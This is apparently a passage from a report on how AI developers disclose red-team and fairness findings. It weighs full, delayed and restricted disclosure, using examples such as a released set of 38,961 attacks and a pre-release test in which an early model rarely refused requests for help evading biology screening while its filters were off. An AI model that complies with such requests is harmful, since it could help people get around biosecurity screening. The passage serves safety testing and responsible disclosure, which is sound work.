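| Next test | June 1, 2027, or after any new successful attack or any change to the model, filter or instructions |
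| Withheld details | The wording of the attacks, which an independent reviewer has seen |

The range in the fairness row means that the filter could have widened the gap by about 2 points without the test detecting it.

The entry also helps critics challenge the decision. Attackers can try many times, so a reader could reasonably agree with the head of security and ask why the agency rejected the version without access to records.

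In a discrimination case, the row for rejected alternatives could serve as evidence for either the agency or the claimants.

### How much should a developer disclose?

Outsiders need details to check a developer's choice, but attackers can use some of the same details. This conflict is greatest for security findings, because the best proof that an attack works is a description that lets someone repeat it.

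Full disclosure lets outsiders check a developer's findings most thoroughly. Of the six red team exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, only three had published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. One of these released all 38,961 of its attacks so others could test their own models. Anyone can rerun these attacks and dispute the results. But attackers can use them too, and an attack on one model may also work on another whose developer hasn't fixed the problem.

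Delaying disclosure gives the developer time to make repairs first. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the system's separate biology filters were switched off. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated model refused every request in that test. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its summary on December 2. Versions with the full safeguards had refused the requests all along, so the weakness was in one layer of protection.

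The public learned that the model had needed a repair only after the repair was in place. This approach works less well when no complete repair exists, as with many jailbreaks. A developer that promises to publish after the fix could then never publish, so it should also set a deadline for either publishing or publicly explaining the delay.

With restricted disclosure, only selected people see the details. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and publishes a summary. It also shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks with selected outside experts, but not with the public. Restricted disclosure suits information that would stay dangerous for years. But the developer usually chooses the reviewers, who may hesitate to criticise a company that controls their access. Their approval would be more credible if they had the right to publish their own conclusions after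 removing dangerous details.

Fairness findings need less secrecy, with one exception. Publishing how often a filter blocks harmless messages from each group helps attackers little and lets the people affected check the developer's figures. Publishing how often the filter misses harmful messages in each dialect, however, could show attackers where it is weakest. A developer can publish the first set of rates immediately and share the second only with outside reviewers until it has improved the filter.

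Developers can almost always publish the following without describing an attack:

- which categories and groups they tested, and how many prompts they used
- over-refusal rates by group, before and after the mitigation
- the limits, when they set them, and any later changes
- the rejected alternatives in general terms, the rule and who decided
- what they have withheld, why, who has seen it and when they will review that choice.

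Overall attack success rates usually belong on this list too, since attackers can estimate them by running attacks themselves. If a severe weakness is still unfixed, a developer may need to delay publishing even these rates, but it can say that it has withheld a security result and give a publication date.
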